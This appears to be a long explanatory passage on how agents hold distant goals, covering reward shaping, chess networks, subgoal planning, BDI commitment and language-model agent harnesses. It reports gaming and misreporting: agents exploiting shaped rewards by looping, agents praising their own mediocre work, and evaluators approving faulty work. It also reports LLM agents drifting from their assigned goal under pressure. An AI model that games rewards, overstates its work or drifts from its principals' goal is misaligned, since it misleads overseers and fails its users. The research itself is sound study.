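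Goal-conditioned values also help when success is rare. If a robot sets out for room 12 but ends up in room 9, its route still shows how to reach room 9. A technique called *hindsight relabelling* stores the attempt a second time with room 9 as the goal, so the robot can learn from it as a success.

### Rewards for making progress

A designer can also make distant rewards easier to learn about by adding smaller ones along the way. This technique, called *reward shaping*, can go badly wrong. Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) describe a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a learning agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

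The courier can fail in the same way. Suppose its designer adds 3 for every step to the right. From the cell next to the larger job, finishing the job earns 10 + 3 = 13. If the robot instead steps away and back forever, it collects 3 on every second step, which is worth about 14.2 at a discount factor of 0.9. The best policy is therefore to keep stepping back and forth without ever finishing the job.

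Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which added rewards are safe. The designer gives each state a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, and adds this reward for moving from s to s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose the courier's four cells have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 from left to right, and a finished job has a potential of 0. Walking to the larger job adds rewards of 2.7, 2.4, 2.1 and −9. These sum to 0 when discounted back to the start, so the job is still worth 7.29. Stepping away from the job and back now reduces the robot's total reward by 1.71.

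This works because each potential is added once and subtracted once in the sum, so it cancels out. Only the starting state's potential remains, and it shifts the total by the same amount whatever the agent does. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that in tasks that end, the final states need a potential of 0. If the smaller job kept a potential of 10, going left would bring 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11, and the courier would choose the wrong job.

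Ng and colleagues also proved that any added reward without this form can make a worse policy look best in some environment, unless the designer knows more about that environment. Multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number also leaves the best policy unchanged. The guarantee covers which policy is best, not how quickly an agent will find it.

The ideal potential is the correct value function. Every right step by the courier would then score 0, and stepping left from the start would score 2 − 7.29 = −5.29, so even a robot that looked only at its next reward would act correctly. But if the designer already knew those values, the robot wouldn't need to learn them, so in practice the potential is a rough guess. In one of Ng and colleagues' test problems, as Klassen describes it, an agent crosses a grid and each move succeeds 80 per cent of the time. The potential was minus the estimated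 number of moves remaining, calculated as the distance to the goal divided by 0.8.

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that an agent with these added rewards learns exactly like one without them that starts with the potentials as its initial action values. The shaping therefore acts only as an initial guess about those values, and a bad guess can slow the agent down. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* reports only a marginal gain in learning speed in tests on a humanoid robot, although the potential-based rewards were much less sensitive to how large the designer made them.

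Many designers still use rewards without the guarantee. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), in which language models write the reward rules, warns that a bonus on every step can encourage delay. A one-time bonus for reaching a milestone avoids the endless pacing but can still change which route is best.

### Grandmaster chess without search

Chess can be used to test how far good value estimates can replace search. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took 10 million human games and had the chess program Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position, with 50 milliseconds of search per move. This produced about 15 billion examples, which they used to train neural networks to predict Stockfish's estimates from the position alone. To play, the largest network, with 270 million parameters, scored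 each legal move once and chose the move with the highest score.

On the website Lichess, this network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against humans, which Ruoss and colleagues call grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. They offer three possible reasons for the gap: humans tend to resign lost positions while programs play on, the two groups rarely play each other and so their ratings may not be comparable, and programs may take greater advantage of the network's occasional tactical mistakes.

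The researchers also ran a tournament that included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero's design:

| Player | Searches during play | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, value network only | No | 1992 | 82.0% |
| Ruoss and colleagues' largest network | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Leela, value network only | No | 2418 | 95.9% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulated lines per move | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
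| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per legal move | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |
| Leela, 400 simulated lines per move | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |

Search still added more than 400 rating points to both AlphaZero and Leela. Memorisation can't explain the new network's results, since only 1.33 per cent of the puzzle positions had appeared in its training data. But the network remained about 400 points behind the version of Stockfish used to train it, and Ruoss and colleagues could not say whether a larger network would close the gap.

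Some of the network's weaknesses came from using values alone. Every position with a forced win counted as a 100 per cent chance of winning, whether checkmate was three moves away or five. The network could therefore switch between winning plans without finishing any of them, and it sometimes drew or even lost. The researchers addressed this by using Stockfish whenever the top five moves all scored above 99 per cent, so the player still used some search. The network also received only the current position as input, so it couldn't detect when a repeated position was about to make the game a draw.

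Later work improved on these networks. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), by Daniel Monroe and the Leela team, adapted the design to chess and aimed for playing strength. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that the paper's networks outperform their own at a similar size and with less computation.

These results make it hard to infer look-ahead from far-sighted behaviour. In the corridor, a courier with correct stored values and a courier that searches four steps ahead take the same route. They differ when something changes. If the two jobs swap places overnight and both couriers receive an updated map, the one that searches goes left in the morning. The other doesn't use a map, so it keeps walking right until enough poor results have lowered its estimates.

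The foresight in the chess network came largely from Stockfish's searches, which took the equivalent of 8,864 days of computing before the network played any games. The network may still do something like look-ahead internally as a position passes through its layers. Among networks with the same total number of parameters, those with 8 layers solved 79.5 per cent of a set of puzzles, while those with 2 layers solved 54.7 per cent. This is consistent with internal look-ahead, but deeper networks are often better even at tasks that involve no planning.

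### Estimates in unfamiliar situations

A learned value is reliable only in situations similar to those the agent has experienced. A courier that has always worked in daylight might give a dark corridor a value of 9 merely because it looks like one that led to a parcel. Hamrick and colleagues suspected this kind of error was why MuZero did worse with an exhaustive search.

Choosing the highest estimate makes such errors worse. Suppose two actions are both worth 5, and each estimate is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low, independently of the other. The higher estimate is 6 three times out of four, so on average the agent expects 5.5 from a choice that brings 5. Temporal-difference learning can then make the estimates for earlier states too high as well. If the agent tries the action, the lower result corrects the estimate. But an agent that learns only from a fixed set of records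 can't try it, so the error may remain.

### When preferences reverse

Even with accurate estimates, a system can fail to follow through on a distant goal if it discounts delay in the wrong way. Psychologists often describe human and animal choices with *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward of size A after a delay of D is worth, in its simplest form,

A / (1 + D)

Suppose an agent values a reward by dividing it by one plus its delay, and it can have 5 after a delay of 1 or 8 after a delay of 3. The smaller reward is worth 5/2 = 2.5 and the larger one 8/4 = 2, so the agent prefers the smaller. Ten steps earlier, when the delays were 11 and 13, the smaller reward was worth 5/12 (about 0.42) and the larger one 8/14 (about 0.57), so it preferred the larger. The agent starts out pursuing the larger reward and switches when the smaller one is two steps away, although it has learned nothing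 new.

A constant discount factor γ can't cause this. Moving both rewards one step closer divides both values by γ, so which one is higher doesn't change. In this example, at every distance, the agent prefers the larger reward if γ is above about 0.79 and the smaller one if γ is below that.

The Bellman equation values the next state on the assumption that the agent will still have the same preferences when it gets there. An agent that discounts hyperbolically and makes this assumption credits its early steps with a larger, later reward that it will end up giving up for a smaller, sooner one. It can do better by predicting that its preferences will change, or by committing itself while it still prefers the larger reward, for example by locking the door to the smaller one as it passes.

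## Breaking a goal into subgoals and keeping to a plan

A system can shorten a long task by choosing an intermediate outcome, or *subgoal*, to work towards first. Suppose the small job is gone from the courier robot's corridor, and a locked door now stands just in front of the job worth 10, which is still four steps to the right of the start. The key is two steps to the left of the start. Picking up the key and unlocking the door take no extra time, so the quickest solution takes eight steps, two left and then six right. At a discount factor of 0.9, it is worth 10 × 0.9⁷, or about 4.78.

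A robot that always moves closer to the job never fetches the key. It walks to the door and stays there, like the beacon-following robot at its wall. Blind search can find the solution, but only by looking eight steps ahead. With two actions per step, that makes 2⁸ = 256 sequences, and only one of them reaches the job. If the robot already knows it needs the key, it can search two steps ahead for the key (4 sequences) and then six steps ahead for the job (64), or 68 in total. The reduction is much larger for longer tasks. Splitting a twenty-step search into four stages of five steps cuts the number of sequences from about a million to 4 × 32 = 128.

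Remembering visited states would help here too, but the state now has to include whether the robot has the key, because the cell next to the door is worth 10 with the key and about 3.49 without it. Tracking the key doubles the number of states, and tracking ten such objects would multiply it by 1,024.

### Means-ends analysis

The saving depends on knowing that the key is the right subgoal. In the late 1950s, Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon built a method for finding subgoals, called *means-ends analysis*, into the General Problem Solver (GPS), a program meant to handle many kinds of problem with one procedure. Newell and Simon's *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (1958) is an early account of GPS.

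GPS compares the present state with the goal and picks the most important difference between them. It then uses a table supplied by its programmers to find an *operator*, a type of action, that reduces this kind of difference. If GPS can't apply the operator yet, its next subgoal is to meet the operator's *preconditions*, the things that must be true first, and it repeats the procedure for that subgoal.

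For the courier, the first difference is that the robot is not where the job is. Walking right would reduce this difference, but the door has to be open. To unlock the door, the robot must be at the door and have the key. Getting the key is harder, so the program deals with that first. To pick up the key, the robot must be in the key's cell, which it reaches by walking left. The program finds this first step by working backwards from the job, even though the step takes the robot away from the job.

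The order of the subgoals matters. If the program had started with getting to the door, the robot would have walked three steps right, five steps back to the key and six steps right again, taking 14 steps instead of 8.

Sometimes a planner cannot complete subgoals one after another, in any order, without undoing some of its work. In a puzzle called the Sussman anomaly, block C sits on block A, and block B stands beside them on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. A program that first gets A onto B has to take A off again before it can move B. If it first puts B on C, A is buried under both. The solution is to start on the first subgoal by moving C to the table, complete the second by putting B on C, and then finish the first by putting A on B. A planner that finishes one subgoal before it considers the next will miss this solution.

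### Describing actions and tasks

To chain preconditions together like this, a program needs a description of every action. STRIPS, a planner that researchers at the Stanford Research Institute developed around 1970 for a robot called Shakey, used a format that many later planners adopted. It lists what must be true before an action, what the action makes true, and what it makes false:

| Action | Preconditions | Becomes true | Stops being true |
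|---|---|---|---|
| Step from one cell to the next | Robot in the first cell, no locked door between them | Robot in the second cell | Robot in the first cell |
| Pick up the key | Robot in the key's cell, key on the floor | Robot has the key | Key on the floor |
| Unlock the door | Robot next to the door, robot has the key | Door unlocked | Door locked |

The planner assumes that everything else stays the same. With these descriptions, it can search for an action whose effects include the required condition, so it doesn't need a separate table of differences. The last column also shows where subgoals interfere, since walking to the key makes "robot next to the door" false. This method depends on somebody writing correct descriptions and on the world matching them. The roboticist Rodney Brooks later argued that robots could do without this kind of planning.

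*Hierarchical task networks* use more of the designer's knowledge. The designer writes *methods* that break a large task into smaller ones, and the planner applies them until only basic actions remain. If the robot has the key, one method might break "do the job behind the door" into going to the door, unlocking it and doing the job. If the robot doesn't have the key, another method might break the task into fetching the key and then doing the job behind the door. The planner only has to choose between methods and fill in the details, so it can handle long tasks quickly. But it can't find a solution that the methods leave out, such as asking a caretaker to open the door. Many language-model agents also work from a list of smaller tasks, written in ordinary language.

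### Options

In reinforcement learning, a system can treat a whole course of action as a single choice. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, called such a course of action an *option*. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the mathematical form of the states, actions and rewards used so far.) An option has three parts:

- an *initiation set*, the states in which the agent can start the option;
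- a policy, which picks the actions while the option is running;
- a *termination condition*, which gives the probability that the option ends in each state.

In one of their examples, the option of opening a door can start wherever there is a door. Its policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and the option ends when the door is open. A single action also counts as an option that always ends after one step, so an agent can choose between long and short options in the same way.

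The Bellman equation needs only a small change. When outcomes are certain, it becomes

V(s) = maxₒ [r + γᵏV(s′)]

where o is an option, r is the discounted reward collected while it runs, k is the number of steps it takes, and s′ is the state where it ends. Suppose the courier has one option for fetching the key and another for taking the key to the job. The second takes six steps and is worth 10 × 0.9⁵, or about 5.90. Fetching the key takes two steps and brings no reward, so the start is worth 0.9² × 5.90, which is again 4.78. The planner has reached this value by considering two choices instead of eight.

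Sutton and colleagues tested options in a simulated grid of four rooms joined by doorways. Each move went in the intended direction two times out of three, and otherwise in one of the other directions at random. The agent had eight options, two per room, each taking it to one of the room's doorways. When the goal was in a doorway, planning with these options gave every cell a good value estimate after two passes. When planning used single steps, accurate values spread by only one cell per pass.

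When the goal was in the middle of a room, the doorway options alone could not solve the planning problem because none of them ended at the goal, so the researchers combined them with single steps. Accurate values spread slowly for the first two passes, until they reached a doorway, and then spread from room to room. By the fourth pass, the estimates were close to correct everywhere.

### What subgoals can cost

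Planning with a fixed set of options finds the best policy that those options allow, which may be worse than the best policy overall. Suppose a spare key lies one step to the right of the start. A courier that could choose freely would pick it up on the way and finish in four steps, for a value of 7.29. A courier whose only option for getting a key leads left would take eight steps, for a value of 4.78. Even with the right subgoal, dividing up a task can fail if the courier solves each part separately. The fastest way to the key might leave it with too little battery to get back to the door.

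Including every individual action among the options removes the first problem but gives the planner more choices to consider at each step. Sutton and colleagues note that extra options can slow planning, and that earlier planners had a similar problem when they stored too many ready-made action sequences.

The doorway options were designed by hand. Getting a system to discover good subgoals itself is much harder. Reward gives little guidance, because an agent can in principle do just as well with single actions as with options. Subgoals help by speeding up planning or learning, and this benefit may appear only over many tasks.

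Researchers have proposed various signs that a state is a useful subgoal. One is that the agent often passes through it on successful runs but not on failed ones. This requires some successes to learn from, and a courier robot that acts at random has only a 1 in 256 chance of finding the eight-step solution in its first eight steps. Another sign is that the state is a bottleneck between two well-connected regions, like a doorway between rooms. On a map of the corridor, the key's cell looks like a dead end. It becomes a bottleneck only if the robot's description of its state includes whether it has the key, so the robot needs to represent the right facts before it can find the subgoal.

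### Why a limited reasoner needs commitment

After choosing a subgoal, a system must decide how long to stick with it. Suppose the courier has taken one step towards the key when somebody opens the door. Fetching the key first is now worth 5.31, while going straight to the job is worth 6.56. Sutton and colleagues proved that if an agent has correct values and drops an option whenever switching is worth more, it will do at least as well as if it had finished every option. An agent with correct values should therefore check at every step whether to switch.

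The proof assumes that checking takes no time or effort. In 1987, the philosopher Michael Bratman argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* that people can't reason this way, because thinking takes time and the world changes while they think. They also need to coordinate what they do now with what they and others will do later. They therefore have to settle some questions in advance and reopen them only if something important comes up. In Bratman's view, this commitment separates an *intention* from a desire. Someone can want to spend the evening both at home and at a party, but can't sensibly intend to do both.

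A simple calculation shows how much value the courier loses by thinking before every move. If it needs one time step to think and thinks only at the start, it finishes on the ninth step and gets a value of 4.30. If it thinks before every move, it takes the same route but finishes on the sixteenth step and gets 2.06.

*Persistence, Intention, and Commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) expressed these ideas in formal logic, including three roles that Bratman gave to intentions. An agent with an intention has to work out how to carry it out, rule out plans that conflict with it, and check whether an attempt has worked, trying again if not. In this account, a committed agent keeps a goal until it believes that it has achieved the goal or never will. A weaker kind of commitment also lets the agent drop the goal when the reason for it no longer holds.

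An agent that rarely reconsiders its plan will miss some better options, but it may still do better overall because it spends more of its time acting. Whether it does depends on how long thinking takes and how often the world changes, and researchers can test this. One objection to commitment is that keeping the old plan looks irrational if the agent would change its mind after thinking again, and the commitment seems to add nothing if it wouldn't. The usual reply is to judge the agent's habit of reconsidering rather than each decision.

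### Belief-desire-intention systems

Software designers took up Bratman's account in *belief-desire-intention* systems, or BDI systems. Rao and Georgeff (1995) describe beliefs as the system's information, desires as its motivation and intentions as the results of its deliberation. Schut and Wooldridge, in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, give a typical control loop:

1. Observe the environment and update the beliefs.
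2. Decide whether to reconsider the current intentions.
3. If so, list the available goals, choose among them, and make a new plan if the old one no longer fits.
4. Carry out the next action in the plan, then start again.

Ideally, the system would reconsider its intentions only when doing so would change them. The only way to be certain is to reconsider, so the system needs a method of predicting the result that takes little computation.

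Designers also have to decide when the system may give up. Braubach and Pokahr, in *Representing Long-Term and Interest BDI Goals*, distinguish three levels of commitment. A *blindly committed* courier keeps trying until it succeeds. A *single-minded* one also stops if it fails, for example because the key has fallen down a drain. An *open-minded* one can also drop the job for other reasons, such as a more urgent delivery.

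Many BDI systems choose from a library of plans written by programmers and don't search ahead before starting one. This makes them quick, but they can begin a plan that uses up something they will need later. The Procedural Reasoning System, an early and influential BDI design, also dropped goals that it couldn't act on yet. As Braubach and Pokahr explain, it treated a goal as finished once it had no more plans to try, so a courier that couldn't find a key would forget the job. They proposed letting a goal stay active without a plan. The courier could then start the job as soon as a key turned up, and until then it would avoid less important tasks that conflicted with the job.

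### Bold and cautious agents

The best-known test of how much commitment to a plan is useful used Tileworld, a simulated grid that Pollack and Ringuette had built to compare agents in a changing environment (*Introducing The Tileworld*, 1990). In the original version, an agent scores points by moving tiles into holes, while holes and other objects appear and disappear at a rate the experimenter controls.

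In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) used a simplified version in which the agent only had to reach a hole before it disappeared. They compared *bold* agents, which finished each plan before making another, with *cautious* agents, which reconsidered before every action. They varied how fast the world changed relative to the agent and measured each agent's score as a share of the points available. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious agents spent time reconsidering plans that rarely needed to change. When the world changed quickly, cautious agents tended to do better, since they could abandon a hole that had disappeared or turn to a new one nearby.

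Later experiments showed that planning time matters as well. Schut and Wooldridge used a 20-by-20 grid, planning times of 0, 1, 2 and 4 steps, and rates of change from 1 to 80. When planning took no time, the bold agent did better up to a rate of about 28, and the cautious agent did better above it. The bold agent's lead in slow worlds is odd, since replanning shouldn't hurt when it takes no time. It possibly arose because the agents always headed for the nearest hole, so a new hole could draw the cautious agent off a better route. Increasing planning time to four steps hurt the cautious agent most, because it had to plan again after every move.

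In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack repeated the comparison in a richer Tileworld where the agent also had to manage its fuel and could earn more by matching the shapes of tiles and holes. The experiment covered 14 levels of commitment and 11 rates of change, with 51 runs for each combination. The most committed agent scored higher on average than the least committed one at every rate. Its advantage was greatest at intermediate rates and was not statistically significant at the slowest and fastest. In slow worlds, agents had enough time to reconsider. As the world sped up, reconsidering did more harm, but so did missing an opportunity. In the fastest world, both agents failed at most of their tasks.

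Unlike Kinny and Georgeff, Pollack found no point at which cautious agents did better. The difference may come from how the agents kept their commitments. Pollack's agents used a filter that screened out options incompatible with the current plan unless they seemed important enough, so even a strongly committed agent could respond to an exceptional opportunity. Tasks in both versions of Tileworld were fairly short and mostly separate, so the results are weaker evidence about projects where months of work lead to one outcome and dropping the plan could waste most of that work.

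Schut and Wooldridge also built an agent that adjusted its own commitment to its plan. It divided the average distance to a cell on the grid by the number of holes it estimated had appeared since it last reconsidered. If its current target was closer than the result, it kept going. With an average distance of 10 and two new holes, for example, it would continue towards a hole 3 steps away but reconsider one 7 steps away. This agent beat both other agents when planning took no time. When planning took four steps, it scored about as well as the bold agent with far fewer moves. However, it had the advantage of being told by the researchers how often holes appeared.

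The agent became less committed when the world changed faster and when planning took longer. The second result is surprising because slow planning is usually a reason to plan less often. Schut and Wooldridge attribute it to the world changing more while the agent makes a slow plan, so that the plan is more likely to be out of date by the time the agent starts to follow it.

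## How language-model agents hold a goal through a long task

A language model has no memory of its own between calls. Each time it runs, it receives a stretch of text, the *context*, and continues it. Anything it does about a goal has to come from that text or from what it learned in training. An agent that works for hours therefore relies on a program, the *harness*, that calls the model repeatedly, each time with the goal and a record of events so far. The harness also runs the model's actions, returns the results to it and stores its notes.

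### One cycle of the agent

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex, a coding agent from OpenAI. The harness first assembles a *prompt* containing general instructions, a list of tools the model may call, rules about which folders it may change, any standing instructions from the user, and finally the user's request. Each item has a role that sets how much weight it should get. System messages rank highest, followed by developer, user and model messages.

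In one of Bolin's examples, the user asks the model to add a diagram to a project's introductory file. The file's contents aren't in the prompt, so the model writes its reasoning and then requests a command that prints the file. The harness runs the command, adds the reasoning, the request and the file's contents to the end of the prompt, and calls the model again. The model can then edit the file, and the harness adds that result to the prompt in the same way. The cycle stops when the model writes a message to the user instead of requesting a tool. A single user request can involve hundreds of tool calls.

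The courier robot could work like this too, with tools for looking around, stepping and picking things up. When it reaches the key, two steps to the left of where it started, its latest observation includes neither the door nor the job, so it still has access to the job only because the request is still in the prompt.

Codex's basic cycle lacks the separate step that the belief-desire-intention systems in the previous section used to decide whether to reconsider a plan. The model chooses each action anew from the whole record, so it can change course at any call, and only the text of that record and the model's training keep it to the plan.

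Sending the whole record with every call makes the total amount of text sent grow roughly with the square of the number of calls. The harness can reuse earlier computation only if the new prompt begins with the exact text of the old one. So when something changes, such as the user's permissions, Codex adds a new message where possible instead of editing earlier ones. As a side effect, the original request stays in place word for word until the context is full.

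### Plans, notes and summaries

Every model has a *context window*, the largest amount of text it can handle in one call. When a conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces the record with a shorter one, a step engineers call *compaction*. In an early version, the user had to request compaction, and the model wrote a summary. Codex now compacts the conversation automatically, and the replacement includes an encrypted item meant to preserve more of the model's understanding than a written summary would.

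A shorter record can leave out something important. If the courier's summary records a trip to the left but not that the robot now has the key, the model may send the robot back for it. A summary could also omit part of the goal, such as an instruction not to open any other door.

Engineers therefore store important information in files that the agent can read again. Coding agents often get standing guidance from a file called AGENTS.md, and for longer projects they may also have a plan file. OpenAI's *Using PLANS.md for multi-hour problem solving* gives a template for one. The plan opens by explaining why the work matters to the user and how to see that it works. The agent must keep four sections up to date: a checklist of progress, surprises and discoveries, decisions with the reasons for them, and outcomes. The plan alone must be enough to restart the work.

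Recording the reasons is useful because the agent may later have to decide whether to stick to the plan. If the courier's plan says "fetch the key because the door is locked" rather than just "fetch the key", the model can infer whether the trip is still necessary once somebody opens the door. OpenAI reports that a very similar file enabled Codex to work for more than seven hours from a single prompt. However, it gives no comparison with a run without the file, so it's unclear how much the plan contributed.

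Codex also has a tool for updating its plan as it works. OpenAI's *Best practices* recommends starting difficult jobs in a planning mode, in which Codex gathers information and asks questions before implementing anything. Memory that lasts beyond one task is harder to design, because the agent has to choose what to store before it knows what it will need. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses a process it calls "dreaming" to help Claude organise its memory and correct mistakes.

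### Fresh starts and separate checks

Anthropic's *Harness design for long-running application development* describes agents that lost coherence as their context filled up. Some also began wrapping up their work too early as they approached what they took to be the context limit. Compaction did not fix this in Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the engineers used *context resets*. The harness started a new agent with an empty context and gave it a file describing the state of the work and the next steps. This took extra time and computation and depended on the file containing everything the new agent needed.

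The next model the engineers used, Claude Opus 4.5, rarely ended its work early, so they dropped the resets. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* concludes more generally that a harness is built on assumptions about what a model can't do by itself, and that those assumptions go out of date as models improve.

Agents also tended to praise their own work even when it was mediocre, so the engineer behind the harness divided the job among three agents. A planner turned a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. A generator then built one feature at a time, and an evaluator tested the running application by clicking through it like a user. Before each stage, the generator and evaluator agreed in writing on the criteria for finished work, of which one stage had 27. If the work fell short, the evaluator sent it back with a description of the faults.

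The engineer compared this arrangement with a single agent, asking each to write a program for making simple video games. The single agent's program looked reasonable, but its games didn't respond to the controls. The three agents produced a working program with some minor flaws, at more than 20 times the cost. This was one pair of runs, judged by the person who designed the harness, so it is weak evidence of how large the benefit usually is. The evaluator needed several rounds of adjustment, because early versions found real faults and then approved the work anyway.

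For the later Claude Opus 4.6, the engineer removed the separate stages and ran the evaluator only at the end. The evaluator still helped with work near the limit of the model's ability, but it was no longer needed for easier work.

### Training on whole tasks

A harness can include the goal and plan in a model's context, but the model still has to act on them. Its initial training teaches it to predict the next piece of text, and developers can then train it on human demonstrations. Neither directly rewards the model for completing a long task. Reinforcement learning can provide that reward by running the entire agent cycle and scoring the result, for example by checking whether a program passes a set of tests.

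In one common training method, the model attempts the same task several times, scoring 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If three of eight attempts succeed, the average score is 0.375, so each success is 0.625 above the average and each failure is 0.375 below it. Training makes everything the model wrote in the successful attempts more likely, and everything it wrote in the failures less likely, in proportion to these differences.

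If attempts that include reading a file, writing a note or running a test succeed more often, training will make these steps more common, even if no one rewards them separately. An early step gets as much credit as the last one, so the model isn't pushed towards quick results as it would be with a low discount factor. The drawback is that a useless command in a successful attempt gets credit too, which is the credit-assignment problem from the section on value estimates.

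In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) give two possible explanations for why some models are less affected by their own earlier mistakes. One is that training with rewards may make models less inclined to continue whatever pattern is in their context and more focused on completing the task. They also point out that rewards make it possible to train on tasks for which human supervision would be too expensive.

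### How errors compound

If an agent completes each step correctly with probability p, and any error ruins the task, its chance of completing t steps is p^t. At 99 per cent accuracy per step, it completes a 100-step task about 37 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent, it succeeds about 90 per cent of the time. The number of steps it can complete with a success rate of s is

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Chance of completing 100 steps | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
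|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 37% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

People often use this arithmetic to argue that language models will fail at long tasks. The AI researcher Yann LeCun made similar assumptions in a 2023 talk that included a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". Sinha and colleagues point out that, once accuracy is high, halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task a model can complete. An improvement from 99 to 99.5 per cent is small on a test of single steps, but it raises the task length at which a model succeeds half the time from 69 steps to 138.

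Real agents differ from this model in two ways. First, they can repair errors. If an agent makes a mistake on 1 per cent of its steps but finds and fixes nine out of ten, only 0.1 per cent of its steps leave lasting damage, and it completes a 100-step task about 90 per cent of the time. An agent can fix a bug that a test reveals, but it cannot restore a file it has deleted without a backup. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that models can now complete longer tasks mainly because they are more reliable and adapt better to mistakes, with better reasoning and tool use also contributing. OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* also emphasises recovery from errors, and describes a cycle of planning, implementing, checking and repairing.

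Second, errors aren't independent. Suppose an agent gets 99.9 per cent of steps right on half of its tasks and 98.1 per cent on the other half. Its average is still 99 per cent, but it completes about 53 per cent of 100-step tasks instead of 37 per cent, because its errors are concentrated in tasks it would often have failed anyway.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* shows this kind of clustering in the results of an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5 on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had been a coin toss, six attempts at the same task would all have had the same result on only about one task in 32.

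### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Errors can also make later errors more likely. To study this without testing planning or knowledge, Sinha and colleagues gave models a prompt listing five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The words served as the plan, so the model only had to carry it out.

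The researchers tested Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without writing out their reasoning. All but the smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 per cent chance of completing 15 turns without an error. If its accuracy had stayed at 99 per cent per turn, that chance would have taken 69 turns to fall below 50 per cent. Larger models lasted longer, although the task required no extra knowledge.

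Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, so an early error didn't by itself make later turns count as wrong. They considered two possible explanations for the decline, that the context had become too long or that the model's earlier mistakes made new ones more likely.

To separate the effect of task length from the effect of earlier errors, the researchers edited the record of the model's past answers and measured its accuracy on turn 100. With all the errors removed, accuracy was still lower than on the first turn, so length itself had an effect. As they inserted more errors, accuracy fell further. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect after 100 turns with a clean record, but errors in the record still lowered their accuracy. The researchers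 call this effect of past errors *self-conditioning*. It may occur because a model trained to continue text also continues a pattern of wrong answers.

Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have made them less inclined to copy the pattern, or they may have worked out each turn independently because their earlier reasoning was removed from the record. Removing old turns also helped models that didn't reason, while telling them to check their answers did not fully solve the problem. This suggests that context resets could also help an agent by removing its mistakes from view, although Anthropic didn't test this explanation.

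Sinha and colleagues then gave models many words at once and measured how many they could add up with at least 80 per cent accuracy. Without written reasoning, even very large models could not manage more than six. GPT-5 with reasoning managed 2,176, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models date from 2025, and the task is artificial and could in principle be divided into parts and done in parallel. The researchers consider success at it necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks. They also found self-conditioning in more realistic tests, including shopping on a simulated website.

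### Goal drift

An agent can carry out every step correctly and still end up working towards the wrong outcome. *Goal drift* is an agent's gradual departure, during a long task, from the goal it was given. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured it by having language models manage a simulated investment fund. The system prompt told the agent either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The researchers chose the stocks so that these goals conflicted, so they could measure drift from the agent's trades rather than its statements.

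In one set of experiments, the agent faced 30 simulated quarters of pressure to change its goal. It read news articles about more successful competitors, emails from unhappy clients and colleagues, and distracting technical questions. Once it started to drift, it also received news praising its new direction. None of the messages directly told it to change its goal.

The researchers measured the share of its budget that the agent invested in line with its goal, in runs with and without pressure. The drift score was the drop in that share under pressure, so a fall from 80 to 60 per cent scored 0.2. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, with 20 runs in each condition. When the prompt simply stated the goal, all four models drifted, with scores from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Adding that this was the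 agent's "one and only goal", and that it should completely ignore the other goal, greatly reduced drift.

Some of the drift under the simpler prompt may therefore come from a reasonable reading of an incomplete instruction. A human fund manager told to maximise profit might also give some weight to clients who complained about emissions. The stronger prompt removed most of that ambiguity.

Arike and colleagues also tested whether agents could return to their main goal after working on an *instrumental goal*, one they pursue because it helps with something else. The agents had to maximise profit until the fund reached a certain size, then switch to reducing emissions. The longer the first phase lasted, the more they drifted from the main goal. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always invested new money correctly in 240 runs, and only occasionally failed to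 sell old stocks, even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens (fragments of text). Across all the models, failing to sell old stocks was a bigger problem than buying the wrong new ones.

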